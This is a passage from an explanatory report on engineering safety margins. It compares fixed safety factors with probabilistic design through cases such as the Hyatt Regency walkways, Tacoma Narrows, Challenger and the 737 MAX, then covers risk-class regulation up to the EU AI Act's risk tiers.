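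The rod, with a β of 3.8, has a calculated failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the engineer has overlooked something, such as corrosion inside a fitting, that would raise the failure probability to 1 in 10. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly 15 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from what the calculation left out. A thicker rod might survive the corrosion even if nobody had foreseen it.

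Experience in the chemical industry supports part of Hansson's case. Pasman and Rogers write in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that independent analysts can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude. Data on equipment failures are scarce, and analysts can't be sure they have listed every way an accident could happen. Pasman and Rogers still want to improve risk assessment rather than abandon it, and they recommend that analysts report ranges of uncertainty and combine evidence from similar plants.

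Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but think that in most applications it can't give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. The Dutch dike studies fit this view well, since their ranking of areas was much more robust than any single flood standard.

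However, Hansson's argument doesn't establish how large the factor should be. Not knowing the probabilities is a reason to want some reserve, but it gives an engineer no basis for choosing between 1.5 and 3.

### A method for making decisions

Under classical decision theory, engineers should choose the reserve with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) point out in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that this principle can serve as a *criterion of rightness*, which defines the right action, or as a *decision method*, which is a procedure for finding it.

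Clausen and Cantwell compare safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who tried to calculate the expected utility of every possible distance would stop watching the road, so even someone who thinks the best distance is the one with the highest expected utility can recommend the three-second rule. They also see safety factors as decision methods for people with limited time and information. A factor can serve this purpose if it leads to roughly the same choices as a full calculation. Clausen and Cantwell admit that engineers can't normally say how much accuracy they give up for simplicity.

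They also connect safety factors with *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions, while four would delay drivers when three already seems safe enough. Critics object that it is irrational to knowingly accept a good-enough option when a better one is available. But the threshold can apply to safety alone. Once a drug is safe enough, its developers can work on making it cheaper. Similarly, the platform's owner can choose the cheapest rod with a factor of 2.

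A uniform safety factor is convenient when safety and cost are hard to compare, but it can lead engineers to miss cheap improvements in safety. An engineer who only had to meet the factor would have no reason to buy a rod twice as strong for a dollar more, even though van Dantzig's cost-benefit method would probably justify it.

### Dividing by ten, twice

Toxicologists face a gap that more calculation can't close, because they can't ethically give people increasing doses of a chemical to see when it harms them. They start instead from the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect in animals. In the simplest case, they divide it by the usual 100:

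$$\text{acceptable dose} = \frac{\text{highest harmless dose in animals}}{10\ (\text{species}) \times 10\ (\text{people})}$$

The second factor of 10 protects especially sensitive groups, such as pregnant women or people with an inherited susceptibility. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

Toxicologists can add further divisors when the evidence is poor. They normally add one below 10 if the animals received the chemical for only 90 days instead of about two years. They can add another, from 1 to 100, if there are gaps in the range of studies.

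The two factors of 10 are defaults for when little is known about a particular chemical. If studies show how sensitive people are compared with the test animals, toxicologists can use that ratio, with an allowance for the remaining uncertainty, instead of the first 10. They can replace the second 10 with a factor based on data about differences among people. That factor is sometimes as low as 1, which makes sense if the evidence already comes from the most sensitive group.

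Clausen and Cantwell explain that better data can raise the divisor as well as lower it. Suppose people are typically as sensitive as rats, but the ratio of their sensitivities varies between chemicals, following a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4. A divisor of 10 then protects people from about 95% of chemicals. Now suppose studies of one chemical reduce this spread to a factor of 1.5. If they also show that people and rats are equally sensitive to it, a divisor of 2 gives the same 95% assurance. If they show that people are eight times as sensitive, the divisor has to be about 16. Both results leave the toxicologists less uncertain, but the second also shows that the chemical is more dangerous than usual. Weighing the equipment on the platform had the same effect when it turned out to be heavier than expected.

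The default can also permit more than the data justify. In a hypothetical example from Clausen and Cantwell, a study finds no blindness in rats at 4 milligrams. Allowing for statistical error, the highest harmless dose for rats lies between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, and people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. The highest harmless dose for people could then be from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. Dividing 4 by the default factor of 10 for species differences gives 0.4 milligrams, which the rule would treat as safe even though the data can't rule out harm.

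### The aircraft factor of 1.5

American aircraft designers have used a factor of 1.5 against breaking since the 1930s. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), an Air Force history, reports that the Army Air Corps introduced the number in 1930 to calculate loads on aircraft tails. The usual aluminium alloy at that time broke at about 1.7 times its yield stress. The alloy with a ratio near 1.5 came into use later and supported a choice that engineers had already made. These dates and figures do not fit the explanation given by Raju and colleagues, who trace the factor to the alloy of the day.

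In the 1920s, designers specified only the load an aeroplane had to bear without breaking, and commonly assumed this was about twice the greatest load it would probably meet. Pilots then began to fly closer to the limit. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8g in a fighter designed for 8.5g. In 1930, tests on another fighter found tail loads of about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed that the safety factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and took the same data as support for it. Muller and Schmid add that the highest acceleration recorded in that fighter would have supported a factor of only 1.33.

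Aeroplanes were flying at two-thirds of their design loads without apparent harm, and in 1934 the Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a general requirement. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, note that engineers could not justify the figure statistically at the time. One of those involved later described it as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

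The factor of 1.5 has lasted partly because lowering it would save little weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.4 would reduce structural weight by 4%, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950. Their simple method for estimating the added risk assumes that loads are normally distributed and that the strength is known exactly. If the greatest expected load is three standard deviations above the mean, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes a load about four times as likely to exceed the strength.

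Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991 after loads exceeded their design limits, mostly in storms or severe turbulence. But in 1985, a Boeing 747 survived a dive of about 30,000 feet in which forces reached 5g.

Engineers also disagree about what the 1.5 factor covers, which makes it hard to know what they could safely remove. In 1939 a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering it because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking point. A colleague dissuaded him by explaining that the factor also allowed for fatigue, inaccurate stress calculations and variations in metal thickness. Zipay and colleagues now insist that it doesn't cover errors in the analysis. They say it is partly meant to protect against unexpectedly high loads, while Raju and colleagues say that uncertain external loads fall outside NASA's factor.

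Muller and Schmid call the 1.5 factor partly rational, because it came from flight experience, and partly arbitrary, because nobody can quantify the protection it gives. They expected engineers to use probabilistic methods more, but warned of "unjustified confidence" in the results. According to *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, engineers have since debated whether drones could have a lower factor because they carry nobody on board.

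### Less margin, more testing

Spacecraft designers did lower the number. Their factor of 1.4 began with an Air Force study of a booster for the X-20, a planned spaceplane. That study combined it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, but NASA programmes later kept the 1.4 and accepted a deformation factor of only 1.0. To compensate for the smaller margin, engineers updated the flight software on launch day to limit loads during ascent, restricted manoeuvres during re-entry and used flight measurements to check their models.

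NASA's standard also relates the factor to the material and to how engineers test it:

| Structure | Test | Factor against breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | A separate copy must bear 1.4 times the greatest expected load | 1.4 |
| Metal | The flight structure itself must bear 1.2 times that load | 1.4, plus 1.25 against deformation |
| Unpressurised glass, robotic missions | Each piece must bear 1.2 times that load | 3.0 |
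| Unpressurised glass, robotic missions | None, analysis only | 5.0 |

These margins are local, but they depend on a few categories that a checker can easily verify. The factor of 1.4 for metal applies to both crewed and robotic missions. The engineers who wrote the standard judged that a lower factor for robotic missions would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

Engineers can also end up using simple factors beyond the cases they were meant for. Early in the shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a factor of 2.0 could replace testing for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests. Other projects gradually treated 2.0 as a general substitute for testing. Zipay and colleagues reject this, because a high factor can't make up for a misunderstanding of how loads pass through the structure. NASA's standard also states that a larger factor does not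 by itself justify skipping the test.

### The price of a collapse

If engineers used probabilities instead, they would have to choose probability distributions, and this choice can change the result enormously. Ditlevsen's *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* examines how much a collapse would have to cost for a design at the target reliability to be the cheapest option. Two probabilistic methods that were about equally justifiable could give answers several orders of magnitude apart.

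The rod shows how this can happen. Suppose that a safety factor of 2 is the cheapest choice, that strength and load both vary by 10%, and that each extra kN of strength costs $100. At the optimum, another kN would prevent exactly $100 of expected damage, so the designer can work backwards to the cost of a collapse:

| Assumed curves | Failure probability | Implied cost of a collapse |
|---|---|---|
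| Normal for strength, Gumbel for load | 40 in a million | $2.6 million |
| Normal for both | 4 in a million | $21 million |
| Lognormal for both | 0.4 in a million | $120 million |

The Gumbel curve is another common choice for extreme loads. All three rows have the same means and coefficients of variation, but the implied cost varies by a factor of nearly 50.

Ditlevsen also found that designs with equal reliability under one method have unequal reliability under another. For example, separate load factors for snow and wind would even out the reliability of buildings only under the curves used to calculate those factors.

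He saw an urgent need for a standard probabilistic code that would set the method and the failure costs for everyone; he did not conclude that engineers should keep the old factors. Such a code would make results comparable, but its standard curves would be partly a convention, like the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft.

### What a fixed factor hides

Supporters of probabilistic design can reply that choosing a safety factor involves the same judgements, but leaves them unstated. An engineer who chooses a factor of 2 for the rod also accepts some probability of collapse and, in effect, assigns a value to avoiding one. Skipping the calculation doesn't show which row of the table is right. The toxicologists' rule has the same problem. It is meant to find a dose "unlikely" to put people at "appreciable" risk, and Clausen and Cantwell point out that both words involve value judgements.

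Fixed factors can also keep engineers from learning. Thoft-Christensen observes that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that most structures never collapse, so their real reserves of strength remain unknown. Engineers who work with pipe networks and weirs can observe performance more easily. Thorburn and MacArthur add that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real risk of failure, which they attribute mainly to gross errors.

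Probabilists also have an answer to Hansson. In Bayesian statistics, a probability can express a degree of belief, so an engineer can include the chance of having overlooked something. Vrouwenvelder says that this approach should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, although engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it. But the result can depend almost entirely on a guess. If the chance of an oversight in the rod example is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the overall failure probability falls from about 11 in 10,000 to less than 2 in 10,000. Choosing a safety factor for unknown dangers also requires a guess.

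Much of the dispute is therefore about who should make these guesses. Designers can state the assumptions in a probabilistic analysis for others to challenge, but a designer under pressure to save money may choose convenient ones, and few readers will have the time or skill to notice. Pasman and Rogers quote a warning that precise numbers can serve as a façade for political decisions. With a fixed factor, a committee makes the judgement once for many projects, and a designer can't quietly change it.

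Calibrated building codes combine the two, since only the committee has to work with probabilities. But someone still has to record what each factor is meant to cover. Aircraft engineers have no agreed record of what the 1.5 factor covers, which is one reason they find it hard to revise.

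## Which failures does a larger margin not prevent?

The partial factors in the European design code make no allowance for human error. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the code, warns that the reliability index β therefore does not necessarily match the actual frequency of failure. JCSS also excludes human error and ignorance from its targets, and assumes that supervision will prevent gross errors. A *gross error* is a mistake in design, construction or use that falls outside the variability the code allows for, such as a missing bolt or an overlooked load.

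### Why structures actually fail

In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a study of 800 failures reported by insurance companies. Love (2011) cites it as finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) notes that many studies attribute 60 to 90% of failures to human error.

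These percentages depend on how researchers find their cases. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three Dutch collections. Adding up their figures for errors in design, construction and use gives:

| Source | Cases | Human error, where the cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a building newspaper | 401 | 83% |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 93% |
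| Confidential reports of mistakes | 189 | 100% |

The last figure is uninformative because that system collected only mistakes. Arbitration cases arise when one party blames another, which probably raises the share of mistakes among them too. The newspaper cases avoid both problems, but the type of error was unknown in 128 of them.

Suppose five of every 100,000 platforms collapse, four because of gross errors and one because of an unusually heavy load or weak rod. Making collapses from heavy loads or weak rods ten times less likely would prevent only 0.9 of the five, or 18%.

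This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that stronger rods give no protection against errors. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, not all of which lead to failure. People catch some, and safety margins probably keep others from causing failure. A survey of failures can't show how many mistakes the margins cover, because it leaves out the structures that survived. Ren and colleagues accept that a large margin can cover some errors, but point out that it doesn't control how often people make them or how serious they are. A rod with a safety factor of 2 can lose a third of its strength and still hold the expected load, but no safety factor helps if someone forgets the nut that holds the rod.

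### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports 113 deaths, while SGH, an engineering firm that investigated for an insurer, gives 114.

In the original drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, and separate nuts on the rods supported each walkway. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one connecting the roof to the upper walkway and the other hanging the lower walkway from the upper one.

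The total weight on the roof stayed the same, but the upper walkway's connections now had to carry both walkways. Similarly, two climbers holding the same rope each support their own weight, but if the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper climber's hands have to hold them both.

The investigators tested copies of the connections and parts from the wreckage. Their results for a connection on the upper walkway were:

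| | Original drawings | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the building code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Estimated average strength | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Average strength divided by design load | 1.01 | 0.46 |

The original connection already fell short of the building code's minimum safety factor of 1.67. Changing the rods then doubled the load on it.

When the walkways fell, the most heavily loaded connection carried at most 95 kN, about half the design load. The walkways' own weight accounted for 84 kN of this, and the crowd, which was not unusually heavy, for 11 kN. The investigators found that neither poor materials nor poor workmanship played a significant role.

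The walkways could have survived that evening if the original connection had met the code, because its strength of 151 kN would have exceeded the 95 kN load even after the change of rods. But a higher safety factor in the code would have helped only if someone had checked this connection against it. The fabricator's drawings carried stamps indicating that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all reviewed them.

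### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The design calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, left out the way it would fail. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Federal investigators concluded that it could safely resist the steady wind forces that engineers normally considered. Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so a bridge that can withstand a steady wind of 100 miles per hour has a safety factor of more than 5 against the steady pressure at 42 miles per hour.

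But the wind also made the deck twist. As it twisted, the air flowed around it differently and pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. A simple equation for a small angle of twist θ is

$$J\ddot\theta + (c - a)\,\dot\theta + k\theta = 0$$

Here *J* is the deck's rotational inertia, *k* its stiffness and *c* the damping, which drains energy from the motion. The term *a* describes the push from the moving air, which depends on wind speed and the deck's shape. In a light wind *c* exceeds *a*, and any twisting dies away. Once *a* exceeds *c*, each swing is larger than the last.

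The deck's strength doesn't appear in this equation. Doubling the strength without changing the stiffness, damping or shape would only delay the collapse by the time the twisting takes to double. In a real bridge the growth eventually slows, so a strong enough deck might survive. At Tacoma the deck tilted by up to about 45 degrees and twisted for roughly an hour before it broke. The replacement bridge had a wider deck and deep open trusses, and engineers tested the design in a wind tunnel.

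Vrouwenvelder distinguishes hazards that nobody could have foreseen from those that engineers knew in principle but overlooked or ignored, and considers the first kind very rare. The Tacoma Narrows collapse was partly of the second kind. Wind had wrecked a suspension bridge at Wheeling in 1854, and the Tacoma deck had bounced in moderate winds since its construction.

### Mistaking success for a margin

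Designers had also been making suspension bridges more slender. The depth of the deck structure was about 1/168 of the main span on the Golden Gate Bridge of 1937, 1/209 on New York's Bronx-Whitestone Bridge of 1939 and 1/350 at Tacoma Narrows. The earlier bridges were still standing, but that did not prove that a much shallower deck would be safe.

NASA officials made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. In January 1986, Challenger broke apart after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and gas had already damaged some of them on earlier flights. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's part of the official investigation, describes how officials had justified flying again. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it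 was cut one full radius deep, so the officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman compared the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings to a beam on a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and Feynman wrote that "there was no safety factor at all." The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

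Even as a calculation, the factor of three was weak. NASA had fitted a formula to the erosion data, but some measurements were twice what it predicted. If the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, the actual erosion could well have been two-thirds, which reduces the factor to 1.5. Gas had also blown past rings that it had not eroded through, so erosion depth did not reliably indicate how close a joint was to failing.

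Feynman found that standards for the shuttle's main engines had slipped too. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied this rule to separate parts, including a set of turbine blades in which engineers had found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule would have limited the blades to half that time, about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Officials defended this limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, though two others that had run at least that long had a total of 17 cracked blades. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, since inspectors could find cracks before they became dangerous. Feynman accepted that this might be true. The main engines did not cause the accident.

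A short run of successes is weak evidence that a system is very safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, which was roughly the working engineers' estimate, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been

$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$$

If management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, 24 flights without a loss were almost certain. Someone who initially thought both estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right after those flights.

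Reducing a margin after a run of successes isn't always a mistake. The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 also came partly from flights without apparent harm, and it has lasted. But those aircraft parts were not permanently deforming, while the O-rings showed damage their designers had not expected.

Success can also weaken supervision. In 2011 the roof of an extension to the FC Twente football stadium in the Netherlands collapsed during construction, killing two people. Workers had loaded it before essential connecting bars were in place. Most of the firms had successfully built an earlier extension, and Terwel and colleagues report that unjustified trust between the firms had led to too little coordination and checking.

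### Building behind the levee

A margin can also change how people behave. Higher levees make low-lying land more attractive to build on, so a flood that gets past them destroys more. Geographers call this the *levee effect*. After a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers planned new levees there. In its cost-benefit analysis, the Corps attributed about four-fifths of the benefits to new development that the levees would make possible. Some of these levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

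Such growth can cancel much of a dike's protection. At Hook of Holland, 75 cm of extra height makes a flood ten times less likely. If the value behind the dike rises fivefold, as the Dutch economy did after 1953, that offsets about 52 cm of the extra height. Only part of those 52 cm is due to the levee effect, because most of the Dutch growth would probably have happened without higher dikes. Almere is a clearer case of the effect, because the city stands on a former seabed and could not exist without its dikes.

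The new homes and businesses have value, so building behind a levee may still be worthwhile. But a designer who counts only the buildings already there will underestimate the damage from a flood and may choose too low a levee. Raising the levee can attract more development, so engineers may also need evacuation plans or limits on building.

### Checking, redundancy and warning

The European code sets three levels of checking. Designers may check their own work on the least critical structures, a colleague checks ordinary buildings, and a separate organisation checks the most critical structures. For the most critical structures, BSI normally prefers measures such as outside checking to a 10% increase in the load factors. In the example of the five collapses, a check that caught 80% of the gross errors would prevent 3.2 collapses, while making ordinary failures ten times less likely would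 prevent 0.9.

Checks lose much of their value when the people making them rely on one another. If three reviewers each miss one error in five and work independently, fewer than 1 in 100 errors get past all of them. If the second and third simply trust the first, 20 in 100 get through. Ren and colleagues add that investigators often stop once they find a "human error", without asking why the person made it or why nobody noticed. The cause might be a rushed schedule or too little money for checking, and blaming the engineer would leave that problem in place for the next project.

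*Redundancy* means that other parts can take over when one fails. Suppose the platform hangs from four 5 kN rods that share the 10 kN load equally, instead of one 20 kN rod. The safety factor is 2 either way. If a worker forgets the nut on the single rod, the platform falls, however thick the rod is. With four rods, the other three can still bear 15 kN if one nut is missing, provided the platform spreads the load between them. Vrouwenvelder explains that engineers call this approach *robustness* and use it to stop local damage, whatever its cause, from becoming a total collapse.

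Redundancy requires the remaining parts to have spare strength, and it helps less when the parts share a fault. The upper Hyatt walkway had six connections to the roof rods, but all six had the same flawed design, so when one failed, the others could not carry its load.

Engineers also prefer ductile materials, which stretch noticeably before they break instead of snapping suddenly. This warning helps only if someone notices it and acts on it. While building a block of flats in Maastricht, workers found cracks in the lowest of a stack of balconies and added a steel support. Nobody investigated further, and in 2003, a few months after the building was finished, five balconies fell and killed two people.

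Inspectors can look for damage or deliberately load a structure to see whether it holds. At the Hyatt, a test at the full design load would probably have broken the connections before the hotel opened. The same kind of test wouldn't have revealed the problem at Tacoma Narrows, because stationary weights don't make a deck twist the way wind does.

None of these measures replaces the margin. Even if every nut is in place, an unusually heavy load can still break a rod that is too thin. The European code allows lower material factors under stricter inspection only because the finished parts vary less. Vrouwenvelder notes that engineers still treat quality assurance and reliability calculations separately. They therefore have no settled way to calculate whether the next $100 is better spent on steel or on an hour of independent checking.

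## How does regulation by risk class set the level of caution?

A risk class can require both stronger products and more checking. Every maker of a product in the class has the same duties, which may include keeping the product's failure rate below a limit, testing it, keeping records and getting outside review. The European building code's consequence classes work this way, as do the classes for cars, factory controls, aircraft, medical devices and, most recently, AI systems.

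### Scoring a hazard

Carmakers use an international standard, ISO 26262, for the electronics in road vehicles. Their engineers consider each way a function could go wrong and give it three scores:

| Score | Severity | Exposure (share of driving time) | Controllability (people who could avoid harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | More than 99% |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% | More than 90% |
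| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Less than 90% |
| 4 | | More than 10% | |

The total determines the class. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. The fault scores 3 for severity because the crash could kill someone, 4 for exposure because people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, and 3 for controllability because fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid a collision. The total is 10, so the braking system has to meet level D. If the fault could occur only on snow, in less than 1% of driving time, the exposure score would be 2 and the total 8, so the system would have to meet level B. One step in exposure or controllability often corresponds to a factor of about ten, so adding the scores is a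 rough way of multiplying the risks.

Makers of industrial control systems use a related standard, IEC 61508, whose four safety integrity levels have explicit failure-rate bands:

| Level | Failures of a system that acts only when needed | Dangerous failures of a system in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 occasions | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
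| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

For example, a chemical tank has a valve that should open when the pressure gets too high. If the pressure gets too high once every five years and the owner will accept one explosion in 10,000 years, the valve may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 occasions, which requires level 3. If the owner would accept one explosion in 4,000 years, the limit would be 1 in 800 and level 2 would be enough.

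These bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A programming error is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, so engineers can't reduce it by choosing better parts. The levels therefore also prescribe methods for writing and testing software, and higher levels require assessors with greater independence. Unlike a larger safety factor, a class can address gross errors as well as ordinary variability.

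### One in a billion

Aircraft designers start from severity alone and work out how rare each failure has to be:

| Severity | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much less safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

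The last figure came from accident records and a guess about how many kinds of failure were possible. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They could not know how many different failures might destroy an aircraft, so they assumed 100 and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one accident in a billion hours. They also ruled out any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable.

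Exposure and controllability still matter, though they have no columns here. A designer who assumes that pilots will notice and correct a fault can classify it as major instead of catastrophic, which makes its allowed probability 10,000 times higher.

A 1976 law established three classes of medical device in the United States. A device's class determines how much evidence its maker must produce, but doesn't specify a numerical failure rate. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers devices such as powered wheelchairs, whose makers usually have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This process is called 510(k) clearance. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, such as pacemakers and heart valves. These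 normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

### A step instead of a slope

A continuous rule, such as van Dantzig's formula, gives each structure its own margin, while a risk class gives one margin to a whole group. In the earlier example of the rod under the platform, suppose a class contains equal numbers of two kinds of platform, whose collapse would do $1 million and $10 million of damage. With the same exponential tail as before, their best margins are 8.5 and 10.8 kN. The cheapest single margin for the class is 10.2 kN, which is the best margin for the average damage of $5.5 million. The platforms that would do less damage are then stronger than they need to be, and the others are nearly twice as likely to fail as they would be with their own best margin.

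Yet using a single margin costs only about $55 more per platform, on average, than using two separate ones. If finding out which kind a platform is costs more than that, a single margin for the class is the better rule. With the power-law tail, the difference is about $600 per platform, so it is worth paying more to tell the two kinds apart. Putting unequal cases in one class is therefore a much more serious fault when extreme loads are common.

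Another problem is that owners near a class boundary can save money by arguing their damage estimates down slightly. Say the next class starts at $10 million of damage and requires a tenth of the failure probability. An owner whose platform would do $10.1 million of damage has to spend $230 to add 2.3 kN, while an owner whose platform would do $9.9 million of damage does not. The first owner can save the whole $230 by arguing the estimate down by 2%. Under the continuous formula, the same reduction would save about $2.

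Classes remain popular because, like fixed safety factors, they are easy for others to check. An inspector can see whether a building is a barn or a concert hall. A firm also knows its duties before it starts designing. These advantages depend on each product being in the right class, and the maker often supplies the information used to classify it.

### When the class is wrong

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen looked at 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA had judged that the device could cause serious health problems or death. Only 21 of the devices, or 19%, had gone through premarket approval, the review meant for high-risk devices. Another 80, or 71%, had come through the 510(k) route, and 8 had needed no review.

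That doesn't show that the 510(k) route is less safe, because far more devices take it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the FDA had cleared about 12,000 submissions by this route in five years, and had given about 170 original premarket approvals. The periods don't match exactly, but the 510(k) route accounted for roughly 70 times as many devices and only about four times as many of these recalls. Some recalls also follow from manufacturing defects that no earlier review would have caught. The same office found that 228 of the cleared submissions were for class III devices, which is more direct evidence of a problem. The FDA had let some types that were on sale before the 1976 law stay on the 510(k) route for decades, so they were in the highest risk class without having to meet the requirements meant for it.

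Boeing put one hazard of the 737 MAX in too low a class. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing put an unintended activation in normal flight in the class "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within about four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the tail movement, but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

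During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same hazard rating without a full reassessment. MCAS still relied on one sensor at a time, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people in total.

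A hypothetical example illustrates how much the assumption about pilots mattered. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major hazard. Nothing serious happens if every crew recovers, but if 1 crew in 100 doesn't, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, a rate 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The hazard's class depends on how often pilots fail to recover, but it doesn't include that rate. After the first crash, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software.

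The House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic, so the company had some warning. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. This is another example of the incentive to stay in a lower risk class, though the records don't prove that anyone lowered the hazard rating on purpose.

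### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The overview published as the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

| Level | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Banned |
| High | Exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, data quality, documentation, assessment before sale |
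| Limited | Chatbots, generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark generated content |
| Minimal | Most other systems | None, but voluntary codes |

The levels can overlap. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) point out in *Self-Service or Not?* that a system can have the duties of both the high and the limited level.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it may be a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. In either case, it is high-risk only if an outside body must assess the product. Second, it may have a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

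Engineers score each car hazard separately, but this list assigns the risk class mostly by the system's purpose. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this approach as an abstract assessment by legislators, who leave part of the concrete assessment to the companies that provide or use AI systems.

One place where they do so is an exemption. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to meet one of four conditions:

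- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that builds a profile of each job applicant and ranks them could not be exempt. A program that only puts applications into a common format could be.

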